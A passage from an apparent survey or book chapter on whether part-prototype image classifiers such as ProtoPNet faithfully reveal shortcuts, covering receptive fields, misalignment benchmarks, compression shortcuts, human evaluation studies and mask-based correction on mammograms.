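The receptive field of a feature vector is the set of pixels that can influence it. In a convolutional network, it grows with every layer. A vector depends on 9 pixels after one layer of 3 by 3 filters and on 25 after two. After a pooling layer halves the grid, each later filter reaches twice as far across the image. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that most backbones in earlier part-prototype papers have an average receptive field of 100 percent of the image at the layer where the head compares vectors with prototypes. VGG-19 had the smallest, at about 70 percent.

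Vision transformers combine information from the whole image sooner. They cut the image into patches and apply self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of all the patches. After a single layer, the vector at a bird's wing can contain information from any part of the photograph.

The activation map takes none of this into account. It treats each cell of ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid as a block of 32 by 32 pixels and interpolates between the cells. This assumes that each vector in the grid was produced by the part of the image at the same position. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a backbone could swap the rows and columns of its grid, and the map would then mark the wrong places. The interpolation also produces smooth contours that suggest far more detail than 49 numbers contain.

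A large receptive field shows only which pixels could matter. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the marked region do matter. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's activation map that anyone can cause without touching the marked region:

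Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖, over all images x̄ that differ from x only outside the region

Here f is the backbone and sim(p, f(x)) is the activation map before enlargement. Nobody can try every possible x̄, so Sacha and colleagues searched for a damaging one. For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the most strongly activated prototype and drew a box around the top ten percent of its map. They then adjusted the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the activation.

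They tested ProtoPNet and three other models, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and TesNet scores a region by projecting its vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance. In the table, the box shift is 100 percent minus the overlap between the old and new boxes. "Overtaken by" is the average number of prototypes from other classes that moved ahead of the tested one. The "aligned" rows show the same models after extra training to reduce misalignment.

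| Model | Box shift, % | Fall in activation, % | Overtaken by | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, aligned | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, aligned | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, aligned | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
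| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, aligned | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |

In the ordinary ProtoPNet, changes outside the box removed nearly a quarter of the activation, so the worst-case error from treating the box as all of the evidence is at least that large. An actual shortcut could have a smaller effect, because real backgrounds differ from noise designed by an algorithm to lower the activation. It could also have a larger effect, because shortcuts typically raise the activation and the algorithm only tried to lower it.

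TesNet's low figures may be partly due to its projection-based scoring rule. Sacha and colleagues suspect that this rule makes it robust, since removing TesNet's special training losses changed little. ProtoPNet's logarithmic activation is very steep near a perfect match, so the same small shift in the feature vector lowers its score more than TesNet's.

The extra training has two components. In the first, the model processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's marked region blacked out, and a loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. The second, masking augmentation, covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. On the birds, masking alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in activation from 23.7 to 5.0 percent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 percent. On photographs of cars, masking alone barely changed the fall (28.4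 percent without it, 28.3 with it), but adding the loss reduced it to 1.3 percent. The second pass makes training about 40 percent longer.

### Maps that hide a shortcut or invent one

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the highlighted location is roughly right but too vague to be useful. In a standard photograph collection, pictures of horses carry a photographer's watermark. A ProtoPNet trained on them has a horse prototype whose activation map highlights the lower left corner of a picture, which contains both grass and watermark text. The map doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

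Their remedy, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), replaces the enlarged grid with a calculation that runs backwards through the backbone. It starts with the prototype's activation and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed:

R(i ← j) = (z(i, j) / z(j)) · R(j)

R(j) is the relevance of unit j, z(i, j) is what unit i contributed to unit j, and z(j) is the total that unit j received. If the activation is 6 and a unit supplied a third of it, that unit gets 2. The calculation repeats layer by layer until the relevance is distributed over the pixels. In the horse picture, the relevance falls on the watermark text. Gautam and colleagues also report that most of ProtoPNet's prototypes picked up features of such artefacts, so there would be no single watermark prototype for a person to find.

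A poor map can also lead someone to suspect a shortcut that does not exist. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of these maps in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They removed up to 2 percent of an image's pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how much of the prototype's activation remained. If the map correctly identifies the pixels the prototype relies on, removing them should make the activation drop sharply.

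ProtoTree's enlarged maps did badly. On the images that the prototypes came from, an average of 98 percent of the activation remained during the deletions. The average was about 77 percent with PRP's ranking and about 91 percent with Smoothgrads, which averages the activation's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image.

The researchers then counted the prototypes that appeared to respond to the background, meaning that less than 5 percent of the highlighted pixels lay on the bird. With the enlarged maps, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes met this criterion, compared with 0.5 percent, a single prototype, with PRP. Anyone who removed background prototypes based on the enlarged maps would have deleted about a third of the model's prototypes, nearly all of them by mistake.

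With PRP, 10 percent of the prototypes in a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone still appeared to be off the bird, compared with 1.3 percent for ResNet-50, although the photographs were cropped to the bird in both cases. The VGG-19 was pretrained on ImageNet and the ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, so either the architecture or the pretraining could be responsible for the difference.

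The background can contribute to the activation even when the highlighted pixels are on the bird. The count includes only the top 2 percent of pixels, and in ProtoTree about 7 percent had to be removed before the average activation fell below a fifth of its original value. Although the receptive fields cover 100 percent of the image, a small part usually accounts for most of the activation. The rest still has enough influence to produce the losses that Sacha and colleagues measured.

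### Restricting what a vector can cover

Carmichael and colleagues prefer to limit the receptive field through the network's design. Their model, PixPNet, takes its feature vectors from an intermediate layer of the backbone, before the receptive fields grow too large. An algorithm calculates exactly which pixels each vector depends on. The activation map assigns each vector's score to every pixel in its receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

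One test of the maps starts from an image of random noise and restores the original pixels in the order the map ranks them. A better map restores the prototype's original activation with fewer pixels. With a VGG-13 backbone cut off at its fourth pooling layer, PixPNet's map needed 13.0 percent of the pixels, and the enlarged map needed 84.1 percent. On a shortened ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for the enlarged map and 4.1 percent for PixPNet's. On a ResNet-50, PRP needed all the pixels, slightly more than the enlarged map. PRP's success in the deletion test therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful map on another backbone or in another test.

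A smaller receptive field reduces accuracy. On uncropped bird photographs, PixPNet reached 80.1 percent accuracy with an average receptive field of 70.4 percent of the image, 79.8 percent with 52.5 percent, and 75.3 percent with 9.7 percent. The most accurate version, at 81.8 percent, is listed with a receptive field of 100 percent, so the claim that the model localises to parts of the image no longer rules out any pixel. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors uses accuracy on the test images to guide training. They used a separate validation set for PixPNet, which makes comparisons with the older models a little unfair to it.

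With the smallest of these receptive fields, water in the far corner of the photograph cannot affect a vector at the bird's wing. But that field still covers 9.7 percent of a 224 by 224 image, or about 70 by 70 pixels, so it can include water directly around the wing.

### Nearness in feature space and visual likeness

Even when the map marks the pixels that matter, a person still has to see what the prototype and the matching region have in common. Chen and colleagues intended ProtoPNet's reasoning to agree with how people describe their own thinking. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this agreement requires the model to score two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person, and they tested both directions.

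In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint to see to photographs of birds, designed to make a prototype of a bird's head match somewhere else, such as the stomach. The model still classified the bird correctly. The noise moved the match for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5 percent of 200 photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. Training against such noise cut these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for ResNet-34.

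The JPEG compression experiment is more worrying because nobody adds noise like that by accident, whereas compression differences could occur in any dataset assembled from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all training photographs of those species at 20 percent JPEG quality. The artefacts are hard for a person to notice, but they indicate which half of the species a bird belongs to. The team then trained ProtoPNet as usual and tested it twice, on photographs with the same species compressed and on the untouched originals. The table gives accuracies in percent for this model, an ordinary ProtoPNet, and one trained with random compression across all species.

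| Backbone | Ordinary training, original images | Compression tied to species, same compression in test | Compression tied to species, original images | Random compression in training, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 76.30 |

On test images with the same compression, the models scored higher than ordinary ones. Without the compression, their accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the species whose training images were all compressed. If those species make up about half of the test images, accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 points.

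This reliance on compression was not visible in the prototypes. In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, the prototype is a part of one bird, and it matches a plausible part of another bird in a compressed test photograph. Removing the compression barely changes how the photograph looks, but the prototype's activation drops sharply and other prototypes become the most active. A more accurate map of the matching region would not have revealed the problem, because compression affects every part of the image, including the bird's head.

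Part of the loss could be a reaction to unfamiliar images, the same ambiguity that arose when Nauta, Walsh and colleagues pasted colour charts into skin photographs. The gain in accuracy on compressed images suggests that the models had also learned the association between compression and species. When compression no longer predicted the species, the gap between compressed and original test images shrank to less than two points, and the activations became steadier, though not completely stable. Hoffmann and colleagues describe such countermeasures as reducing accuracy, and accuracy is lower than the 80 to 82 percent, but the shortcut had contributed most of that difference. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on original images ranges from 0.6 points higher to 1.9 points lower.

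Someone has to suspect compression before they can apply this remedy. In a hospital dataset, scanner noise or an export program's settings could play the same role, and a doctor who checked the patches would see anatomy in all of them.

### Scoring colour, shape and texture

Some of these hidden criteria can be measured. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, add a few numbers to each prototype to indicate which visual properties it depends on. They make five altered copies of an image, with reduced contrast, reduced saturation, different hues, warped shapes or smoothed texture. For each alteration i, prototype j and image k, the importance is the drop in activation at the same location:

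local importance = g(j, k) − ĝ(i, j, k)

where g is the activation on the original image and ĝ the activation on the altered one. For a prototype as a whole, they average this over the training images and weight each image by its original activation:

global importance = Σₖ (local importance · g(j, k)) / Σₖ g(j, k)

The weights reduce the influence of images that lack the relevant part. Suppose a change of hue lowers a prototype's activation from 4 to 1 on one image and leaves it at 0.2 on another, where the part is absent. The plain average of the two drops is 1.5, but the weighted average is 2.9, close to the drop of 3 on the image that contains the part.

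One prototype came from a spotted catbird, a green bird with a dotted pattern. According to the scores, the prototype depends on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all on hue, which explains why it matched a patch of a different colour on another species. A person would probably take the prototype for a detector of green plumage.

The method tests only the properties that someone has thought to alter. Compression isn't among the five. If a prototype responds to compression artefacts, smoothing the texture would probably remove some of them and produce a high texture score, which a viewer would then attribute to feathers. The alterations also apply to the entire image, so a prototype that depends on blue water gets a high hue score whether the displayed patch shows the water or the wing of a bird above it.

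### A prototype for a wing over water

The last kind of failure can occur even when the box is in the right place and the patch shows something the prototype really does respond to. Imagine a backbone that describes each region with only two numbers, the first for how much the region looks like a gull's wing and the second for how much water there is around it. All the gulls in the training photographs are over water, so after projection the gull prototype sits at (1, 1). With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's formula gives these activations:

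| Region | Feature vector | Squared distance from (1, 1) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing over water | (1, 1) | 0 | 9.21 |
| Wing over land | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Water, no wing | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.69 |
| Land, no wing | (0, 0) | 2 | 0.41 |

In a photograph of a gull at sea, the prototype's activation is highest on the wing, at 9.21, compared with 0.69 on open water. In a photograph of a gull in a field, it is again highest on the wing, but at only 0.69, compared with 0.41 on bare ground. The activation map marks the wing in both photographs because the box encloses the highest values in each image, however low they are. But if the prototype has a weight of 1, the wing adds 8.5 points less to the gull's score in the field than at sea.

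A viewer who compares only the boxes will conclude that this is a wing prototype. One who also reads the activations will notice the drop but can't tell what caused it, because a wing without water and water without a wing have the same activation. Even small differences in the background lower the activation considerably. If the second gull had flown over a slightly narrower stretch of water, with a feature vector of (1, 0.9), the activation would be 4.6, half that of a perfect match.

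Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, and none is labelled "water". But the JPEG experiment has the same structure, with compression in place of water, and its prototypes lost much of their activation when only the hidden half was missing. The clustering loss even favours such a prototype when every gull in the training photographs is over water.

PRP might help here by highlighting some of the water along with the wing, but a viewer could easily dismiss that as imprecision. Restricting the receptive field would not remove the water between and around the feathers. The reliable check is to cut out the gull, place it on land and compare the activations. Deleting the prototype afterwards would discard the wing as well as the water, unless someone first separates the two in the backbone's features.

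### Prototypes that mislead by design

All these failures can arise in ordinary training. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) examined how someone could make the explanation fail on purpose. They produced versions of ProtoViT, a part-prototype classifier with a vision transformer backbone, that recognise bird species although every prototype shows a piece of a car. The best one was 85.7 percent accurate, compared with 87.2 percent for the same model with bird prototypes. In one of its explanations, the strongest evidence for the least auklet, a small seabird, is the resemblance between the bird's eye and a headlight.

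Baniecki and Biecek also manipulated PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone X-rays. These models changed their prediction when a planted cue was present, but the displayed prototypes either stayed much the same or drew attention to something else. Some activation must have changed, but the patches don't show why.

Both results require control over the model or its training, so they aren't evidence that shortcuts in ordinary models are hidden this way. They do show that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee premise 3, and that high accuracy and a tidy explanation, even together, don't confirm it. The matches are also easy to rationalise. For example, some of the car prototypes seem to pair orange feathers with orange paint, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are guesses about what the model has learned.

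They also tested models that nobody had manipulated, and could not reproduce PIP-Net's ability to recognise unfamiliar images. Their skin and bone models accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. The datasets differ from those in the original tests, but prototypes learned from skin lesions or X-rays should have matched very little in a photograph of a bird.

### What the newer designs improved

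Researchers have responded by developing scores for prototype quality and models that score higher. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2023) proposed two such scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Consistency is the share of prototypes that fall on the same annotated part of the bird, such as the beak, in at least 80 percent of the images where that part is visible. Stability is how often a prototype stays on the same parts after someone adds random noise to the image.

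Their model has a module that makes the similarities between regions in the deep layers resemble those in the shallow layers, where receptive fields are still small. A second module aggregates the activations to keep information about other classes out of the scores. Carmichael and colleagues list the model's results on the bird photographs next to those of other models. All figures are percentages.

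| Model | Images | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | cropped | 100 | 80.2 | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| ProtoPool | cropped | 100 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| TesNet | cropped | 100 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | cropped | 100 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| PixPNet, VGG-16 | full | 52.5 | 79.8 | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| PixPNet, VGG-13 | full | 9.7 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 45.0 |

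By this measure, only a quarter of ProtoPNet's prototypes reliably correspond to one part of a bird. Huang and colleagues' model nearly triples that share and is more accurate, but it leaves out projection, so its prototypes aren't the feature vectors of real training patches. PixPNet keeps projection and does nearly as well on consistency, but it is less stable under noise than ProtoPNet. The consistency and stability scores both use a fixed box of 72 by 72 pixels around the match, whatever the receptive field, so they don't measure influence from outside that box.

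Consistency and stability scores also can't detect a prototype's response to water. A prototype at (1, 1) marks the wing in every photograph, whether at sea or in a field, so its consistency score could be perfect. Its stability score could be perfect too, because random noise doesn't turn water into land. To detect a mixed prototype, a benchmark would have to replace the backgrounds and compare the activations themselves.

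PIP-Net's label-free training addresses visual likeness more directly, because it discourages prototypes from depending on anything that differs between the two altered versions of an image, such as colour. This applies to compression only if compression is one of the alterations. Pardyl and colleagues' comparison of prototypes with and without fine-tuning suggests that not fine-tuning the backbone can help with meaning. It doesn't help with location if the backbone is a transformer like DINOv2, whose vectors can each include information from the whole image.

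The simplest response is to leave the backbone unchanged and show people more training patches. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single patch for each prototype with several, at comparable accuracy, so that viewers can look for what the patches share. If they are all the same shade of blue but show different shapes, the prototype probably responds to colour. This works as long as the features a viewer needs to tell apart don't always appear together in the training images. If gulls were photographed only at sea, every patch would show a wing and some water, and comparing the patches would not alert the viewer that the prototype might be responding to the water.

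## Whether people recognise a spurious prototype

If the displayed patches do show what a prototype responds to, then according to premise 4, a person who looks at them will recognise a shortcut. How likely this is depends on which of three judgements the person has to make.

The easiest thing to judge about a prototype is whether its patch lies on the object. If a prototype in a bird classifier shows a piece of sky, anyone who knows what a bird looks like can see that the patch is not part of the bird.

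Judging whether a feature is legitimate evidence for the label takes more knowledge. Suppose a prototype in a hip-fracture model responds to low bone density. Its patch lies on the bone, but low density only makes a fracture more likely and doesn't show that there is one. Whether the model should use this feature depends on the model's purpose, which people can't tell from the patch. The same is true of the possible signs of arthritis in PIP-Net's hip prototypes.

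Noticing a shortcut without a warning is harder still, because the viewer has to think of looking for it. If one hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its X-rays and that hospital treats most of the fractures, a classifier could learn to predict fractures from the mark. A radiologist who knows bone density well may overlook the mark, having learned to ignore such things. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a real hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner.

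### Judging patches and matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge six part-prototype models. The models had a ResNet-18 backbone and classified birds, cars, or seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives.

In one task, workers saw two prototypes and marked one, both or neither as good. The instructions defined a good patch as one containing relevant and identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In a second task, workers judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new image showed the same concept. In a third, they saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image and guessed which class the model had chosen. The table gives percentages and includes two models not described earlier. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype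 shift relative to each other, and SPARROW adds losses meant to make each prototype distinct and coherent.

| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Model's decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

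The first column mostly measures whether patches lie on the object. Davoodi and colleagues chose subjects that the workers would recognise, but did not expect them to tell bird species apart. A worker could therefore see that a patch showed a wing, but would struggle to judge whether that wing identified the species. TesNet's 95 percent suggests that few of its prototypes show only background, but a prototype that responds to a gull's wing together with the water around it would also pass this test.

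The high scores for guessing the model's decision are less impressive than they look. Each prototype came with a class number and its relative activation, so workers could pick the class that appeared most often among the strongest prototypes without studying the patches. Davoodi and colleagues also kept only the images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. ProtoPool scored badly because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes.

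The way a patch is drawn can mislead people even on the easy judgement. ProtoPNet's rectangle sometimes included part of the object when the activation was on the background, so Davoodi and colleagues outlined the area of high activation. A viewer who saw only the rectangle could mistake such a prototype for part of the bird.

Pardyl and colleagues tested whether people could apply a prototype to a new image. They showed 120 participants prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a model whose visual concepts are linked to words, and asked them to pick the matching region out of four in a new photograph. Participants chose correctly 69 percent of the time with DisParQ, 60 percent with PIP-Net and 53 percent with CFM. Guessing would give 25 percent, so people do learn something from the patches. However, Pardyl and colleagues warn that a visually coherent concept may still encode a spurious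 correlation.

### Naming what a feature responds to

A viewer has to know what a feature is before calling it illegitimate. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using six vision transformers and answers from 377 participants. They extracted features from each network with a sparse autoencoder and showed each feature as nine strongly activating images with heat maps, plus a synthetic image designed to activate it. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words.

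The researchers scaled the click scores so that a location with average activation scored 50 and the best location scored 100. The median was 86 for a network trained on ImageNet labels. It was lower for four general-purpose networks of about the same size: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Participants also agreed less with one another when they described the general-purpose networks' features. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click scores and the least agreement, so a viewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have understood a feature.

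This finding is a reason for caution when putting a prototype head on a general-purpose backbone, but Colin and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features, not prototype heads, and a different method can extract clearer features from the same network. DisParQ's prototypes, which people matched fairly well, come from DINOv2. DINOv2 also scored best on most of the automatic measures Pardyl and colleagues used to compare how well different backbones' concepts fit object parts.

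Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to understand if they responded to a small area of the image. Across the six networks, the correlation between this property and the click scores was 0.91. Scanner noise and compression affect the whole image, so a feature that responds to them may well be among the hardest to name.

Their score for descriptions uses CLIP to compare the participant's words with crops around the strongest activations. This measures whether the description fits what is visible, so a description can score well while leaving out something the feature depends on. For example, "a gull's wing" would score well for a feature that also needs water to activate.

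People can correctly name what a prototype shows and still not know whether it is a legitimate feature for the class. In *Tell me why (2025)*, a study of prototypes on general-purpose backbones, evaluators sorted 50 images for each of 77 prototypes by what the prototype seemed to show. On average, 86 percent of a prototype's images fell into its most common category. One such category was "human", but a person in the picture could be an obvious shortcut for one class and reasonable evidence for another. The study did not examine whether the prototypes justified a particular class.

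### Recognising wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people notice when an explanation supports a wrong answer. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heat-map methods. They hid the names of the bird species so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2 percent of the correct predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 percent. In another task, participants saw four predictions with explanations and had to find the correct one. They succeeded 54.5 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With GradCAM, which draws a heat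 map for an ordinary network, participants succeeded 71.2 percent of the time, although the interfaces differed too much for a strict comparison.

Kim and colleagues also asked how similar each prototype looked to the region it had matched. The answers were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06, and had no significant relation to ProtoPNet's.

Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* relied on graded ratings, which people interpret differently, and that it did not show viewers the activations. The second objection is important for shortcuts because, without the activations, a viewer can't see that a gull prototype responds far less to a wing in a field than to one at sea.

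Later results are mixed. *EPIC (2025)*, which adds prototype explanations to an already trained network, reports that users were confident about correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared two groups of 25 people judging a simulated racing car, and the group that saw prototypes anticipated the car's failures better than the group that saw no explanation.

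On familiar images a shortcut usually leads to the right answer, so viewers have even less reason to doubt the explanation than when the classifier makes an error. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Davoodi and colleagues planted a shortcut for participants to find, so their studies provide only indirect evidence about premise 4.

### Finding a shortcut without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues did plant shortcuts, though not in prototype models. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as sound if fewer than 10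 percent did.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, a heat map of influential pixels; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on concepts specified in advance; or influence functions, which pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

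| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the shortcut model, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for detecting an unknown shortcut. That is fair if the goal is to stop a bad model, but the explanations had some use. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4.

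Measurements of the heat maps help explain the hesitation. On hand X-rays with a tag, the shortcut models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. For background blur, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. When the researchers put a tag on an image and gave it to a sound model, the similarity to the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61, so a viewer could easily see a highlighted tag that had no effect on the prediction.

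*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some of these methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for how well a method does this. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person has to notice it.

### What carries over to prototypes

Adebayo and colleagues deliberately left out models that are interpretable by design. Two of the problems they found are smaller for a prototype head. False alarms are easier to rule out, because the weight and activation of a tag prototype give its exact contribution to the class score. This contribution doesn't include any effect the tag has through other prototypes.

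Spotting a shortcut from prototypes also depends less on which test image the viewer opens, because prototypes show patches from the training data. A heat map can reveal a tag only on an image that has one. But there can be many prototypes to check. In the user study for *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks (2025)*, only 27 of 1,509 prototypes were clearly confounded, and the participants knew what to look for.

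The difficulty of noticing background blur applies equally to prototypes. If a shortcut is hard to see, a patch that contains it will look ordinary, as Hoffmann and colleagues' compressed bird photographs did. Influence functions also show people training examples, and their result is discouraging, since participants gave a median rating of 3 whether or not the model was sound. Prototypes might do better because they mark a region and show its match in the new image, but this would need to be tested with viewers who have not been warned.

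### Helping the viewer

Some experimental evidence supports showing several patches for each prototype. In Ma and colleagues' user study, people who saw several patches were 62.1 percent accurate, while those who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were 51.5 percent accurate, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Viewers can also report that a prototype's patches don't belong together. In *Personalized Interpretability*, users who considered a prototype inconsistent sorted its patches into two concepts, and the model split the prototype accordingly. The users then judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent. Like comparing patches, sorting them can't separate two features that appear together in every patch.

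Whole source images supply context that a crop removes. A full hip X-ray may show the edge of the bed, which would suggest that it comes from the emergency room, while a close-up of the joint may not. But a full image also contains many more things that could be the shortcut.

Domain experts are most useful for deciding whether a feature is legitimate. *ProtoSSL (2026)*, which applies prototypes to electrocardiograms, asks participants whether the highlighted stretch of the recording is a good, clinically appropriate example of the diagnosis. The pathologist in Sun and colleagues' study played a similar role. But the person to ask about a scanner mark may be the technician who operates the scanner or whoever assembled the dataset.

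Once someone suspects a particular feature, an intervention test is better evidence than anyone's impression of the patches. Researchers could apply Adebayo and colleagues' check to a prototype model almost unchanged, by adding the scanner mark to images without it and recording both the predictions and the activations. A similar test could show that the model uses bone density, but a doctor would still have to decide whether it should.

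If nobody suspects a shortcut, the hospital's records may help more than the patches. Researchers could compare each prototype's activations across scanners, hospitals and export settings among patients with the same diagnosis. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, even if every patch looked like ordinary bone. It would not prove a shortcut, because patients with the same diagnosis may still differ between hospitals. The comparison also only works for recorded properties.

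## Correcting prototypes with image masks or concept feedback

Setting prototype weights to zero can remove a shortcut from a model. This worked for PIP-Net's colour charts, but it left roughly half of the emergency hip X-rays without a score. The alternative is to keep the prototypes and train them to match relevant features. People can guide this training by marking the relevant pixels in an image or by pointing to examples of what the prototypes should no longer match.

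### Masks on mammograms

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used masks after finding a flawed prototype in an ordinary ProtoPNet. The model classified the margins of breast masses in mammograms as spiculated (with spikes, which suggest cancer), indistinct or circumscribed (sharply defined). Its accuracy on validation images was high, but one prototype for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue.

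A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. Barnett and colleagues turned each marking into a mask m, which has the value 0 at relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else. They then added a penalty to ProtoPNet's training loss:

FineLoss = Σᵢ (Ownᵢ + Otherᵢ)

Ownᵢ = Σ ‖mᵢ ⊙ A(p, xᵢ)‖, over prototypes p of class yᵢ

Otherᵢ = Σ ‖S(p, xᵢ)‖, over prototypes p of all other classes

S is the grid of a prototype's activations on image xᵢ, and A is the same grid enlarged to image size. The symbol ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which sets everything inside the relevant region to zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a prototype has an activation of 3 on the marked margin, 4 on healthy tissue and 0 elsewhere. If it belongs to the image's class, the mask removes the 3 and the penalty is 4. If it belongs to another class, it shouldn't activate anywhere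 on the image, so both activations count and the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5.

The thirty images with fine markings make up only about 8 percent of the training set, but the other images needed annotation too. Radiologists had drawn a rectangle around every mass, which takes much less of an expert's time than tracing the margin. For images without fine markings, the loss penalises activation outside the rectangle. Each training batch contained 75 images with a rectangle and 10 with fine markings.

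Barnett and colleagues introduced activation precision to measure the effect. It takes the 5 percent of pixels where a prototype's activation map is highest and gives the share of them that lies in the relevant region. They calculated it for the whole lesion and for the finely marked margin. The table also gives the AUC for classifying the margin in 78 test images.

| Model | AUC | Activation precision, lesion | Activation precision, marked margin |
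|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16 with GradCAM | 0.947 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

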